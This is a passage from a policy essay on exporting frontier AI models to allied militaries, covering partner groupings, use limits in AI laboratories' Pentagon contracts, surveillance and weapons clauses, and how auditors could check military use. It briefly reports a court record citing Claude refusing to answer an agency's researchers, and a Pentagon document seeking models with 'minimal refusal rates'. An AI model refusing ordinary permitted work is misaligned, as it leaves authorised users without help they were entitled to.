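The Trump administration has formed its own group of technology partners, called Pax Silica. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its first declaration on 12 December 2025. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes the declaration as non-binding. The aim was to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on, and to protect sensitive technology. Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration* reports that the State Department also named "foundational AI models" among the technologies that members should build trusted systems around.

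Pax Silica grew quickly. India joined in February 2026, after tension with Washington over its purchases of Russian oil, according to Fortune (2026). By June the members included Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists Canada's absence among the common criticisms but still considers the initiative well placed for its purpose.

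That purpose is economic, and the members would be a strange group of military recipients, because Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia while Canada belongs to NATO and the Five Eyes.

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", including software, that would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage to hostile actors who acquired them. The weights of a frontier model fit that description well. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with security and resilience.

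The declaration commits them to guard such technology but doesn't entitle any of them to receive it. It could still help an exporter judge a recipient. If a working group produced common standards for protecting data centres, an exporter would already know much of what it needed to know about the network of a ministry that met them. Some signatories evidently hope to gain influence by contributing. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, who offered the group his country's "operational and technological experience" in defence and cyber.

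The lists disagree about several states:

| State | On Meta's list by 2025 | Among the new cyber partners OpenAI listed by July 2026 | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland | Only through NATO and EU institutions | Yes | No |
| Turkey | Only through NATO | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
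| UAE | No | No | Yes |

The lists differ because each had a different purpose. An official who approved a military export because the buyer was a "trusted partner" would first have to say whose list they were relying on.

### Hard cases

NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, serves 32 nations, some of which would have trouble qualifying for a model on their own. American arms law sensibly allows an international organisation to qualify as a buyer itself, provided it promises not to pass an item to anyone except its officers, employees and agents. By analogy, a Turkish engineer at the NCIA could use a model for the agency's work, but could not lend the account to colleagues at the defence ministry in Ankara. The exporter would assess the agency's function and network rather than average the human rights records of 32 governments.

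The analogy does not cover what the engineer learns. If the model finds a flaw in software that all the allies use, the agency will want to tell them, and each ally will then know how to attack anyone who has not fixed the flaw. An exporter could require the agency to report flaws to the software's maker first, but it could hardly expect NATO to keep them from its own members.

A partner at war has the strongest claim to a model, but supplying one carries some of the greatest risks. Ukraine needs help against constant cyber attacks, and American law permits arms sales for purposes including self-defence. But Ukraine's networks are among the most heavily attacked in the world, and Russian forces could capture equipment near the front, so hosted access is preferable to installed weights. OpenAI's choice of a civilian ministry and civilian infrastructure also reduces the risk that its model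 will contribute to attacks, although civilian and military uses overlap. The army uses the same power grid, and the digital ministry has helped to run programmes that supply drones to the front.

War also produces new evidence about how a military behaves. An exporter that has approved a whole state can respond only by keeping or dropping it, and it will usually keep an ally. An exporter that approves individual units can restrict just one of them, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some services to one Israeli military unit. This works only if the supplier knows which unit is using which account.

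Another hypothetical case is a Gulf state that has signed the San Francisco Declaration, hosts American forces and buys much of its telecoms equipment from China. Its air force wants a model to protect its own networks. The state qualifies on its ties with Washington, and the network-defence unit has no record of abuses. But a company close to the government runs the data centre, and Chinese engineers maintain part of it. The exporter would need to investigate that company as carefully as the air force, because the company's staff could copy any weights stored there.

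Hosted access through named accounts might be acceptable if the computers officers use to log in are not compromised. The exporter could promise a local installation once the operator had replaced the equipment and its maintenance staff. The air force might reply that it can download a Chinese model today. That is a reason to offer hosted access quickly, but it does not make the data centre any safer for closed weights.

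Governments can also change after the model arrives. American law cuts off assistance when a military coup removes an elected leader, but a subscription that the recipient pays for probably doesn't count as assistance under that law or the Leahy laws. It is harder to write a rule for elections, because a new government may move closer to Moscow while staying in the alliance, and a list of treaty partners would not show the shift.

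With hosted access, the exporter can review the recipient after each change of government and end the access if necessary. If the weights are on the recipient's premises, that review comes too late, because the new government already has them. When the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, the Taliban captured large amounts of American equipment, and they would also have captured any model on the government's servers. Before transferring weights, an exporter should therefore ask whether it would trust the governments likely to hold power while the model is still useful, including those the current opposition parties might form.

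## What the recipient may do with the model

After an exporting government approves an ally's air force to receive a model, it still has to decide what the air force may do with it. It sets use limits, which are terms that forbid certain uses or attach conditions to them. A use limit is a promise, so unlike a classifier or a trained refusal, it works only if the recipient keeps its word. But it can cover uses that no classifier would recognise.

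### Forms of use limit

A supplier can forbid listed uses and allow all others, allow only listed uses, or allow any lawful use.

How the contract defines allowed uses matters most for uses that nobody foresaw. Suppose an allied navy starts using a model to search its sailors' emails for signs of political disloyalty, which the contract doesn't mention. A contract that lists only forbidden uses would allow this, while one that lists permitted uses would forbid it until the two sides amended the contract. If the contract allowed "any lawful use", the answer would depend on how the navy's own lawyers interpreted their country's privacy and employment law.

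A list of permitted uses suits a narrow product such as OpenAI's Daybreak, but it is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, which customers buy partly for uses they haven't thought of yet. A ministry's list would soon be out of date, or it would contain entries as broad as "operational planning" and exclude very little. The best-known military contracts instead grant broad permission with a few exceptions.

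### The Pentagon's contracts

An export agreement would probably start from the contracts that the same laboratories have signed with the Pentagon. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The details come from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of records the outlet obtained by suing.

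In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. By early May, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic had refused.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", with exceptions. The company announced three red lines, which prohibit using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

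The clauses OpenAI published are weaker than the announcement. They prohibit using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy, and the directive cited in the contract requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The clause on other high-stakes decisions also applies only where existing rules require human approval.

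The surveillance clause is stronger because OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add wording after a public backlash, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had not yet formally signed the addition. The new wording forbids intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought on the market. This goes further than "any lawful use", because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, as Anthropic's chief executive points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). But the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that targets foreigners and incidentally collects data on Americans.

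OpenAI also says that a later change in the law cannot loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the law as it stands today. The published excerpts cite a specific dated version of only one rule, the Pentagon directive. OpenAI has not released the rest of the contract, which may settle whether later changes to the other rules would apply.

The records that The Intercept obtained fill only part of this gap. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so this is weak evidence of how closely anyone oversees them.

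Another document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The document is still decent evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. An allied defense ministry might well want the same, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to an army.

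#### Google

Google's terms are known only through the press. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that under the contract the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty, so "should not" reads more like a statement of what both sides expect.

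Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract with the Pentagon as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The reported wording is broader in one respect, though, because it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not.

#### Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other uses. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions during negotiations but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei objected to the surveillance on principle, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

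The two sides also disagreed over exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. On 27 February, after a deadline passed, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes.

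The courts have split over them. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet one of the statutes' definitions of a supply-chain risk. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

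On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, holding that the second statute does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The California court had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

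On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, based on how the court has treated similar rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

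Neither decision settles which use limits a laboratory may put in a contract. But if the appeals ruling stands, an American court will have accepted that a supplier's power to train restrictions into a model is a security risk to the customer. Allied defence ministries have even more reason to make that argument, because their supplier is foreign.

### The same clauses abroad

These clauses would limit very little if OpenAI and the Polish defence ministry copied them unchanged into a contract. They cite the Fourth Amendment, American surveillance statutes and a Pentagon directive, none of which governs the Polish army.

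#### Whose law

In a Polish contract, "lawful" would most naturally mean lawful under Polish law and the treaties that bind Poland. Allies have different legal limits on operations that a model could help plan. Norway belongs to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, Finland left it in January 2026, and the United States never joined. An "any lawful use" contract would therefore bar the Norwegian army from using the model to plan an anti-personnel minefield but allow the Finnish army to do so.

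An exporter could require each use to be lawful under the exporter's law as well. That would keep it from helping an ally do something it forbids its own forces to do, but many American rules make no sense for a foreign army. A better rule would allow a use only if the exporter's forces could lawfully do the same thing in the recipient's place.

The recipient can also change its law. A government with a majority in parliament could legalise a forbidden use within weeks, so the contract should specify the dated version of any law it relies on. The recipient's own lawyers will be the first to interpret the law, often in secret, and an exporter that wants a say in the interpretation has to secure it in the agreement.

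#### Whose population

A ban on surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" would stop the Polish ministry from watching American tourists but still let it watch Poles. Replacing "U.S." with "Polish" would protect Poles but not Ukrainian refugees living in Poland.

OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, are better on this point. They apply to allied customers too, and define domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction".

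This still leaves people in other countries unprotected. An allied intelligence service could use a model to monitor Americans in bulk, since to the ally this is foreign intelligence, and pass the results to Washington. The Pentagon would have information that its own contract forbids it to gather with the model. A longstanding executive order bars American intelligence agencies from asking others to do what the order forbids them to do themselves, but it does not stop an ally from offering the information unasked.

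Other clauses are suited to American institutions. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. In Australia and Canada, which both have cyber partnerships with OpenAI, the national cyber defence centre is part of the signals intelligence agency, so the same clause would exclude the most obvious user. OpenAI's contract also restricts use for domestic law enforcement. This suits a country whose army rarely polices its citizens, but it would be a poor fit for Italy, where the Carabinieri are a branch of the armed forces and do police work every day.

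#### Whose idea of human control

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control. If a recipient has no such policy, the clause adds nothing to the law.

An exporter therefore has to choose who decides whether a human is in control. If the recipient's defense ministry decides, it could revise its own policy during a war. If an AI laboratory decides, it would be judging an ally's weapons, a role the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. The exporting government is better placed than either, but its officials would need to know how the weapon works and how soldiers use it, and even close allies don't share all of this information.

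OpenAI's principles do not require a person to approve every action, but they do require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the length of time. It would help if an agreement set specific limits on each, leaving less to judgement. For example, it could allow a system to attack only armoured vehicles, inside a marked area of 20 square kilometres, for up to six hours after an officer switches it on. The recipient might find these limits too rigid in a fast-moving battle, but both governments would know what they had agreed.

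#### Cloud and staff

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under the Pentagon deal because such weapons would need a model on the device itself. But a drone with a radio link could take instructions from a model in the cloud, so the argument is incomplete even for the Pentagon. It fails entirely for an ally that insists on a disconnected installation and then copies the model onto its own hardware.

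The company also relies on staff with American security clearances, which do not by themselves admit anyone to a Polish classified network. Poland would have to agree to let a foreign company's employees watch its operations, and it might reasonably suspect that they would report to Washington.

### A surveillance clause rewritten

The surveillance wording added in March shows how much a clause has to change. The original protects Americans against intentional domestic surveillance by their own military. A constructed version for an allied defence ministry might read:

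> The recipient shall not use the model for mass surveillance of its own nationals, of anyone else in territory it controls, or of nationals of the exporting state. Analysing purchased personal data counts as surveillance. The recipient may use the model to monitor a named person under a warrant from a court listed in the annex. It shall not use the model to conduct surveillance for a state whose own contract forbids that surveillance. No later change in the recipient's law widens these permissions.

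The phrase "territory it controls" extends the protection to people under occupation. This would have mattered for the Israeli military unit that lost access to some Microsoft services in 2025. According to press reports, the unit had stored recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, most of whom are not Israeli nationals.

The new clause drops "intentionally", so the recipient cannot excuse bulk monitoring by saying it was looking for someone else. But the clause depends on the word "mass", which the parties would also have to define, perhaps by capping the number of people whose data the model may analyse without a warrant.

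A warrant requirement protects against misuse only to the extent that the court issuing the warrants is independent. If the recipient has no independent court to name in the annex, the exporter should consider whether the ministry ought to have the model for intelligence work at all.

The last sentence will probably be the hardest to negotiate. A parliament may resent a foreign contract that holds the country to an earlier version of its own law. The exporter can answer that parliament can still pass any law it likes, and that the contract restricts only the use of this model.

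Mass surveillance of third countries remains allowed. An exporter could forbid that too, but its own intelligence agencies do it, and allies would notice.

### Limits from arms sales and alliance commitments

For decades, arms exporters have set written limits on how buyers may use weapons. The Arms Export Control Act allows the United States to sell weapons to other governments only for listed purposes. The main ones are internal security, legitimate self-defence, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and collective operations consistent with the UN Charter. A government that buys through Foreign Military Sales promises to use the weapons only for the listed purposes.

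This list of permitted uses is very broad, and the act does not define legitimate self-defence. When Israel used American F-16s to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it called the raid self-defence. The US secretary of state told Congress that Israel might have broken its agreement, but the US government never reached a final conclusion.

Copying this list into a contract for a model could also do harm. "Internal security" is a permitted purpose, so a government could claim that the agreement allowed it to use the model to watch its own population.

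In 2021, NATO and its members committed to six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. Explainability is the hardest to meet with a frontier model, because its developers can explain only part of how it reaches an answer.

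The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The endorsing states commit, among other things, to use military AI consistently with international law, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to test systems for clearly defined purposes. The testing commitment is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because such a model isn't built for a clearly defined purpose.

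| Limit | Legally binding? | Does it cover a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| The law of armed conflict | Yes, on every army, whatever its contract provides | Yes, as it covers any means of fighting |
| Permitted purposes in American arms law | Yes, on the US government; on the buyer through its sales agreement | Usually not, because the model is not a defence article |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | No, a political commitment by the allies | Yes |
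| The 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| A use limit in a commercial contract | Yes, between the laboratory and the recipient | Yes |

A laboratory or an exporting government can make the non-binding texts binding by writing them into an agreement. NATO members could hardly object, since they have already made these commitments publicly. But many of the phrases are too vague to enforce, so the drafter would still have to specify, for instance, what a ministry must log to meet the "traceability" requirement.

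### Hard cases

#### Finding a flaw to patch it or to exploit it

Suppose a ministry's cyber unit uses a model to find a flaw in its own copy of an industrial control program. The unit owns the copy, so it has authorised the test. Power stations in a hostile neighbouring country run the same program, and until somebody patches the flaw, the ministry can use its knowledge of the flaw for defence or attack.

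Limiting the unit to "defensive" research would not help much, because it does the same work whether it finds flaws to fix them or to use them in an attack. OpenAI's principles reject a strict line between offence and defence for a similar reason. The contract can instead require the unit to report each flaw to the software's maker within, say, 30 days. A military that kept a flaw secret for an attack would then be in breach of the contract once the deadline passed.

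The United States would find it awkward to require every recipient to report flaws promptly, because its own agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for intelligence or military use. They do so under an official process for weighing disclosure against secrecy. The United States could ask its closest allies to run a similar process, and it could require all other recipients to report promptly.

#### Ranking targets for a human to approve

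An artillery brigade could use a model to rank possible targets from drone footage and intercepted messages, with an officer approving each strike. OpenAI's published weapons clause allows this because the model doesn't direct any weapon independently. Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons doesn't forbid it either. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

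The officer's approval may be a weak check if the model proposes too many targets. One officer reviewing 200 targets a day over an eight-hour shift has two minutes and 24 seconds for each, and at 1,000 a day has less than 29 seconds. The officer also sees only what the model ranked highly, and may never see the footage that would have cast doubt on a target.

A useful limit would therefore specify how the review is done as well as who does it. It could cap the number of targets per officer, require a source other than the model for each strike and forbid using the ranking in populated areas. Google's reported wording comes closest to this because it requires "appropriate" oversight for target selection, but it doesn't define the term. In its principles, OpenAI promises heightened scrutiny of systems like this one and says that its decisions will build up like case law. It plans to share those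 precedents internally, so an allied ministry could not look up how OpenAI had treated a similar request.

#### Logistics for an unlawful operation

An ally could invade a smaller neighbour in a war that most other states consider illegal. The ally's army could use a hosted model to schedule fuel, spare parts and trains. This use would involve no autonomous weapons or surveillance, and every prompt would look like ordinary freight planning.

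The laboratories' exceptions do not cover an illegal invasion, because they concern how the recipient uses the model and not what the war is for.Permitting "any lawful use" excludes such an invasion only if someone other than the invader decides what is lawful. OpenAI's principles rule out helping with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and similar violations, but an army can start an illegal war and still obey the rules for fighting it.

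Under US arms law, an army that uses American trucks to invade a neighbour without a claim to self-defence breaks its promise about how it would use them, even if the trucks carry only fuel. An export agreement for a model could include the same promise and let the exporting government forbid the model's use in a named operation. That government would also have a legal reason to do so, because under customary international law a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can share responsibility for it.

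The recipient would know that the exporter could bar the model's use in an operation that the recipient considers vital and legal. It would probably ask that the exporter be able to do so only on narrow grounds, such as a finding by an international court or a vote in an alliance council. Both take time, and a short war might end before either happened.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. One can object to company limits without sharing his view of Anthropic, because voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elects a laboratory's chief executive. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI argues that companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Khlaaf, a critic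 of military AI, told The Intercept that it is worrying when corporations decide matters that are ultimately obligations of states.

Company limits are also easy to escape while laboratories compete. The Pentagon signed its classified deal with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. A foreign ministry that disliked one laboratory's terms could likewise turn to another laboratory.

The best reply is that governments have mostly not set the limits. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any on military AI. If companies stopped setting limits now, the only ones left would be existing law and any the customer set for itself. A laboratory also knows things about its model that a ministry doesn't. A warning that the model is too unreliable to choose targets alone is like an aircraft maker's load limit, which few people would call a veto over the air force. A customer that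 dislikes the terms can decline to buy, though that option is less helpful to a ministry that already depends on the model in wartime.

In a domestic contract, "let the government decide" means that the customer sets its own limits. An export involves two governments, and the recipient could use the Pentagon's argument against Washington. A Polish minister might say that Polish voters, not American officials, decide how Poland defends itself. Washington would have trouble calling that unreasonable after insisting on "any lawful use" for itself. Its better answer is that it shares responsibility for what it supplies, and that the people whom a foreign army harms cannot vote in either country's elections.

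For exports, the exporting government should set limits on what the recipient may use the model for and whom it may watch or attack, and should agree these limits with the recipient's government. The laboratory should state what the model cannot do reliably and should remain free to refuse a sale. This would give the laboratory less power over allied armies than Anthropic sought over its own country's armed forces. It would also spare the laboratory from having to argue alone with a defence ministry about whether a war was legal.

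## Auditing a military user

A contract can forbid an artillery brigade from using the model to rank targets in towns, but the exporter also needs a way to find out whether the brigade does it anyway. An audit checks, through records, inspection or monitoring, whether the recipient keeps the agreed terms. It has to establish that the recipient is running the approved model, keeping it where the exporter sent it, letting only approved people use it, and observing the use limits.

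### The evidence an auditor can get

The available evidence depends on how the supplier delivered the model.

| What the audit must establish | Evidence under hosted access | Evidence in a disconnected installation |
|---|---|---|
| The approved model is running | Laboratory's own deployment records | Hashes of the installed files; test questions |
| Approved people use it | Account and login records | Recipient's account records; site visits |
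| It stays where the exporter sent it | Login locations; usage volumes | Seals; counts of servers and drives; site visits |
| The recipient keeps the use limits | Prompts and logs; classifier alerts; cleared engineers | Logs the recipient keeps; cleared engineers, if the recipient admits them |

Under hosted access, the laboratory knows which model it is running. In a disconnected installation, an auditor can compute a hash of the model's files, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the hash matches the laboratory's reference, the files are the approved ones, but the system may still be using a different model to answer the soldiers' questions. Fine-tuning can also leave the original files unchanged, because a common method stores the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The auditor therefore has to hash everything the server loads,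 and should also ask the running system some test questions and compare its answers with those of a reference copy.

Account records show whose login was used, but not who used it. If the recipient sends all its requests through its own portal or an integrator's software, the laboratory sees a single customer, and only that system's records can show whether a request came from a network defender or an artillery officer. In a disconnected installation, the recipient keeps all these records. A visiting auditor can compare the accounts with the current staff list.

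Under hosted access, the auditor looks for signs that access has spread, such as logins from an unfamiliar network or a jump in usage without new staff. If the model runs on the recipient's premises, the auditor can inspect seals and count drives. This inspection catches carelessness, but it cannot prove that nobody copied the model files before the visit.

How a military uses a model is the hardest thing to check. The laboratory can read prompts on its own servers if the contract allows it, and its classifiers flag some of them. Security-cleared staff, like those OpenAI promised for its Pentagon contract, may notice something no classifier would, such as a list of journalists newly added to a logistics tool. But they see only the projects they work on, and their employer wants to keep the customer. If a recipient runs the model on a disconnected system and does not admit outside staff, its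 own logs may be the only record of what it did.

### How the United States checks exported weapons

American officials have monitored exported weapons for decades, and auditors have measured how well they do it. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme, described in GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), covers weapons that the US government itself transfers. Officers at American embassies must check at least one US-supplied item each quarter, usually while they are visiting a base for other reasons. Sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, get "enhanced" monitoring, which means an annual count by serial number and an inspection of the storage site. One officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

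#### Inventories in wartime

These counts fell far behind schedule in Ukraine. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that in June 2023 counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored items, or 59%. The embassy had too few monitors, they could not travel freely, and until December 2022 they had no procedures for working in a war zone. An overdue count does not mean that a weapon was lost, and the inspector general did not examine whether any weapons had been diverted.

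By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12%, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). Much of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces count the weapons and report the results themselves. But GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) found that the Pentagon had never formally assessed whether this modified monitoring worked. The Pentagon still had not completed an assessment in March 2026. GAO also found that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they arrived.

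US monitoring of weapons supplied to Israel got worse during the war in Gaza. The Pentagon had records for 69% of closely monitored items before the war and for 44% in November 2024, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025), as summarised in Noury's *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). The audit also found that officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment.

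Re-transfers, in which other countries passed American weapons on to Ukraine, were another weak point. The State Department approved requests for them in 12 days on average. Defense One (2024) quotes GAO's finding that Pentagon officials often did not know of these transfers until the weapons entered Ukraine, "if at all". The inspector general found no inventory data for 30% of the closely monitored items that reached Ukraine this way.

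#### Misuse and follow-up

Golden Sentry mostly checks whether the recipient still has the equipment and stores it safely. The inspector general describes it as a programme to verify that recipients use weapons as agreed, but Pentagon officials told GAO that it was not designed to do that. They said they relied mainly on reports from third parties. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) gives an example of what this can miss, in which Guatemalan officials allegedly misused Jeeps provided by the Pentagon several times, including once to intimidate American embassy staff. The Pentagon agreed to evaluate whether its monitoring could detect misuse, but in December 2025 it was still working with the State Department to set up a study.

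When officials learn of a possible violation, they may do little about it. In February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 incidents. Officials had learned of 12 from the news or social media, and recipients had reported 15 themselves. The State Department is supposed to investigate, but 23 of the 53 open cases were more than three years old, and it had told Congress of only three violations since 2019. In one case an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the responsible State Department official told GAO he had not investigated.

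#### Blue Lantern

The State Department runs its own programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons that companies sell directly. The office that sets policy for commercial arms exports manages it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Officials may check a foreign buyer before they grant a licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of the more than 350 checks they closed, 27% were unfavourable. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate.

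The law firm's article on the previous year, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, reports that more than a third of checks were unfavourable. Officials pick suspicious cases, partly from a watch list of about 295,000 names, so these figures don't estimate how many buyers break the rules. An unfavourable result can also mean little more than inconsistent paperwork. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*, 67 of 226 checks in the 2022 fiscal year were unfavourable, but they turned up only three unauthorised re-transfers and no documented diversion.

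### What carries over to software

Neither programme would normally cover a general-purpose model, which is usually not a defence article. A government could extend them, and some of their methods would suit a disconnected installation. Inspectors could visit the recipient's data centre instead of a storage site, and check seals on a server much as they check them on a missile container. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Transferred to U.S. Southern Command* (2025) recommended more detailed guidance on how inspectors should verify requirements on their security checklists. A checklist for a server room would have to explain how to confirm that a network port is disabled, since an inspector can't tell by looking at it.

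Inspectors can verify missiles by counting them, but this method works poorly for AI models. If an inspector finds a missile in its container, nobody else has that missile. A hash can identify a model's files as precisely as a serial number identifies a missile, but an identical set of files may be running in another building. Annual visits are also too infrequent, since a technician can copy the files in an afternoon.

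In other ways software is easier to audit. A server can record every prompt, whereas nothing on a Jeep shows whether its driver used it to intimidate people. An exporter could therefore learn far more about how an army uses a model than the Pentagon learns about how armies use its weapons. If the laboratory hosts the model, it can also collect records during a war without sending anyone to the front, which avoids much of the trouble that auditors found in Ukraine. But reviewing prompts takes more work than counting serial numbers, because someone has to read a prompt, and often the prompts around it, to judge whether the user broke a rule.

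### How many sessions an auditor would have to read

Auditing a military user could require a lot of reading. Zorz puts NATO's use of OpenAI's models at up to 300 billion tokens a month. If a session, meaning one continuous piece of work with the model, averages 50,000 tokens, NATO would run 6 million sessions in its busiest month. If one session in 100,000 broke the rules, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 60 violating sessions that month.

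Let p be the share of sessions that involve misuse. The chance that n randomly chosen sessions are all innocent is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one misuse needs this to be no more than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, n has to be roughly 3/p, or 300,000 sessions if p is 1 in 100,000. If reviewers recognise misuse only half the time, the rate they can detect is p/2, and the required sample doubles.

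| Share of sessions with misuse | Misuses a month | Sessions to read if reviewers recognise every misuse | Sessions to read if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

At ten minutes per 50,000-token session, which is quick, reading 300,000 sessions would take 50,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 300 people. On average, they would find about three of the 60 misuses. If they found none, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that misuse was rarer than one session in 100,000, so there could still be dozens of cases a month.

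Auditing a smaller military doesn't take proportionally less work, because the required sample size depends mainly on how rare misuse is. A force with 300,000 sessions a month, three of which involve misuse, would have to let the auditor read about 190,000 of them, or nearly two-thirds.

Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect widespread misuse, but it is poorly suited to finding rare abuses. It works much better if the auditor already knows where to look. Suppose all 60 misuses come from one small unit that runs 6,000 sessions a month, or one misuse in every 100 sessions. Reading 300 of that unit's sessions would be enough. But if the auditor did not know which of 1,000 such units to suspect, reading 300 sessions from each would bring the total back to 300,000. Tips from insiders and journalists can greatly reduce the reading required. Press reports prompted Microsoft's review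 of an Israeli military customer in 2025.

An exporter that cannot afford 300 readers should prefer use limits that a computer can check by counting log entries, such as a cap on the number of targets each officer approves in a day. A requirement that officers exercise "appropriate" judgement cannot be checked this way.

### The conflict with military secrecy

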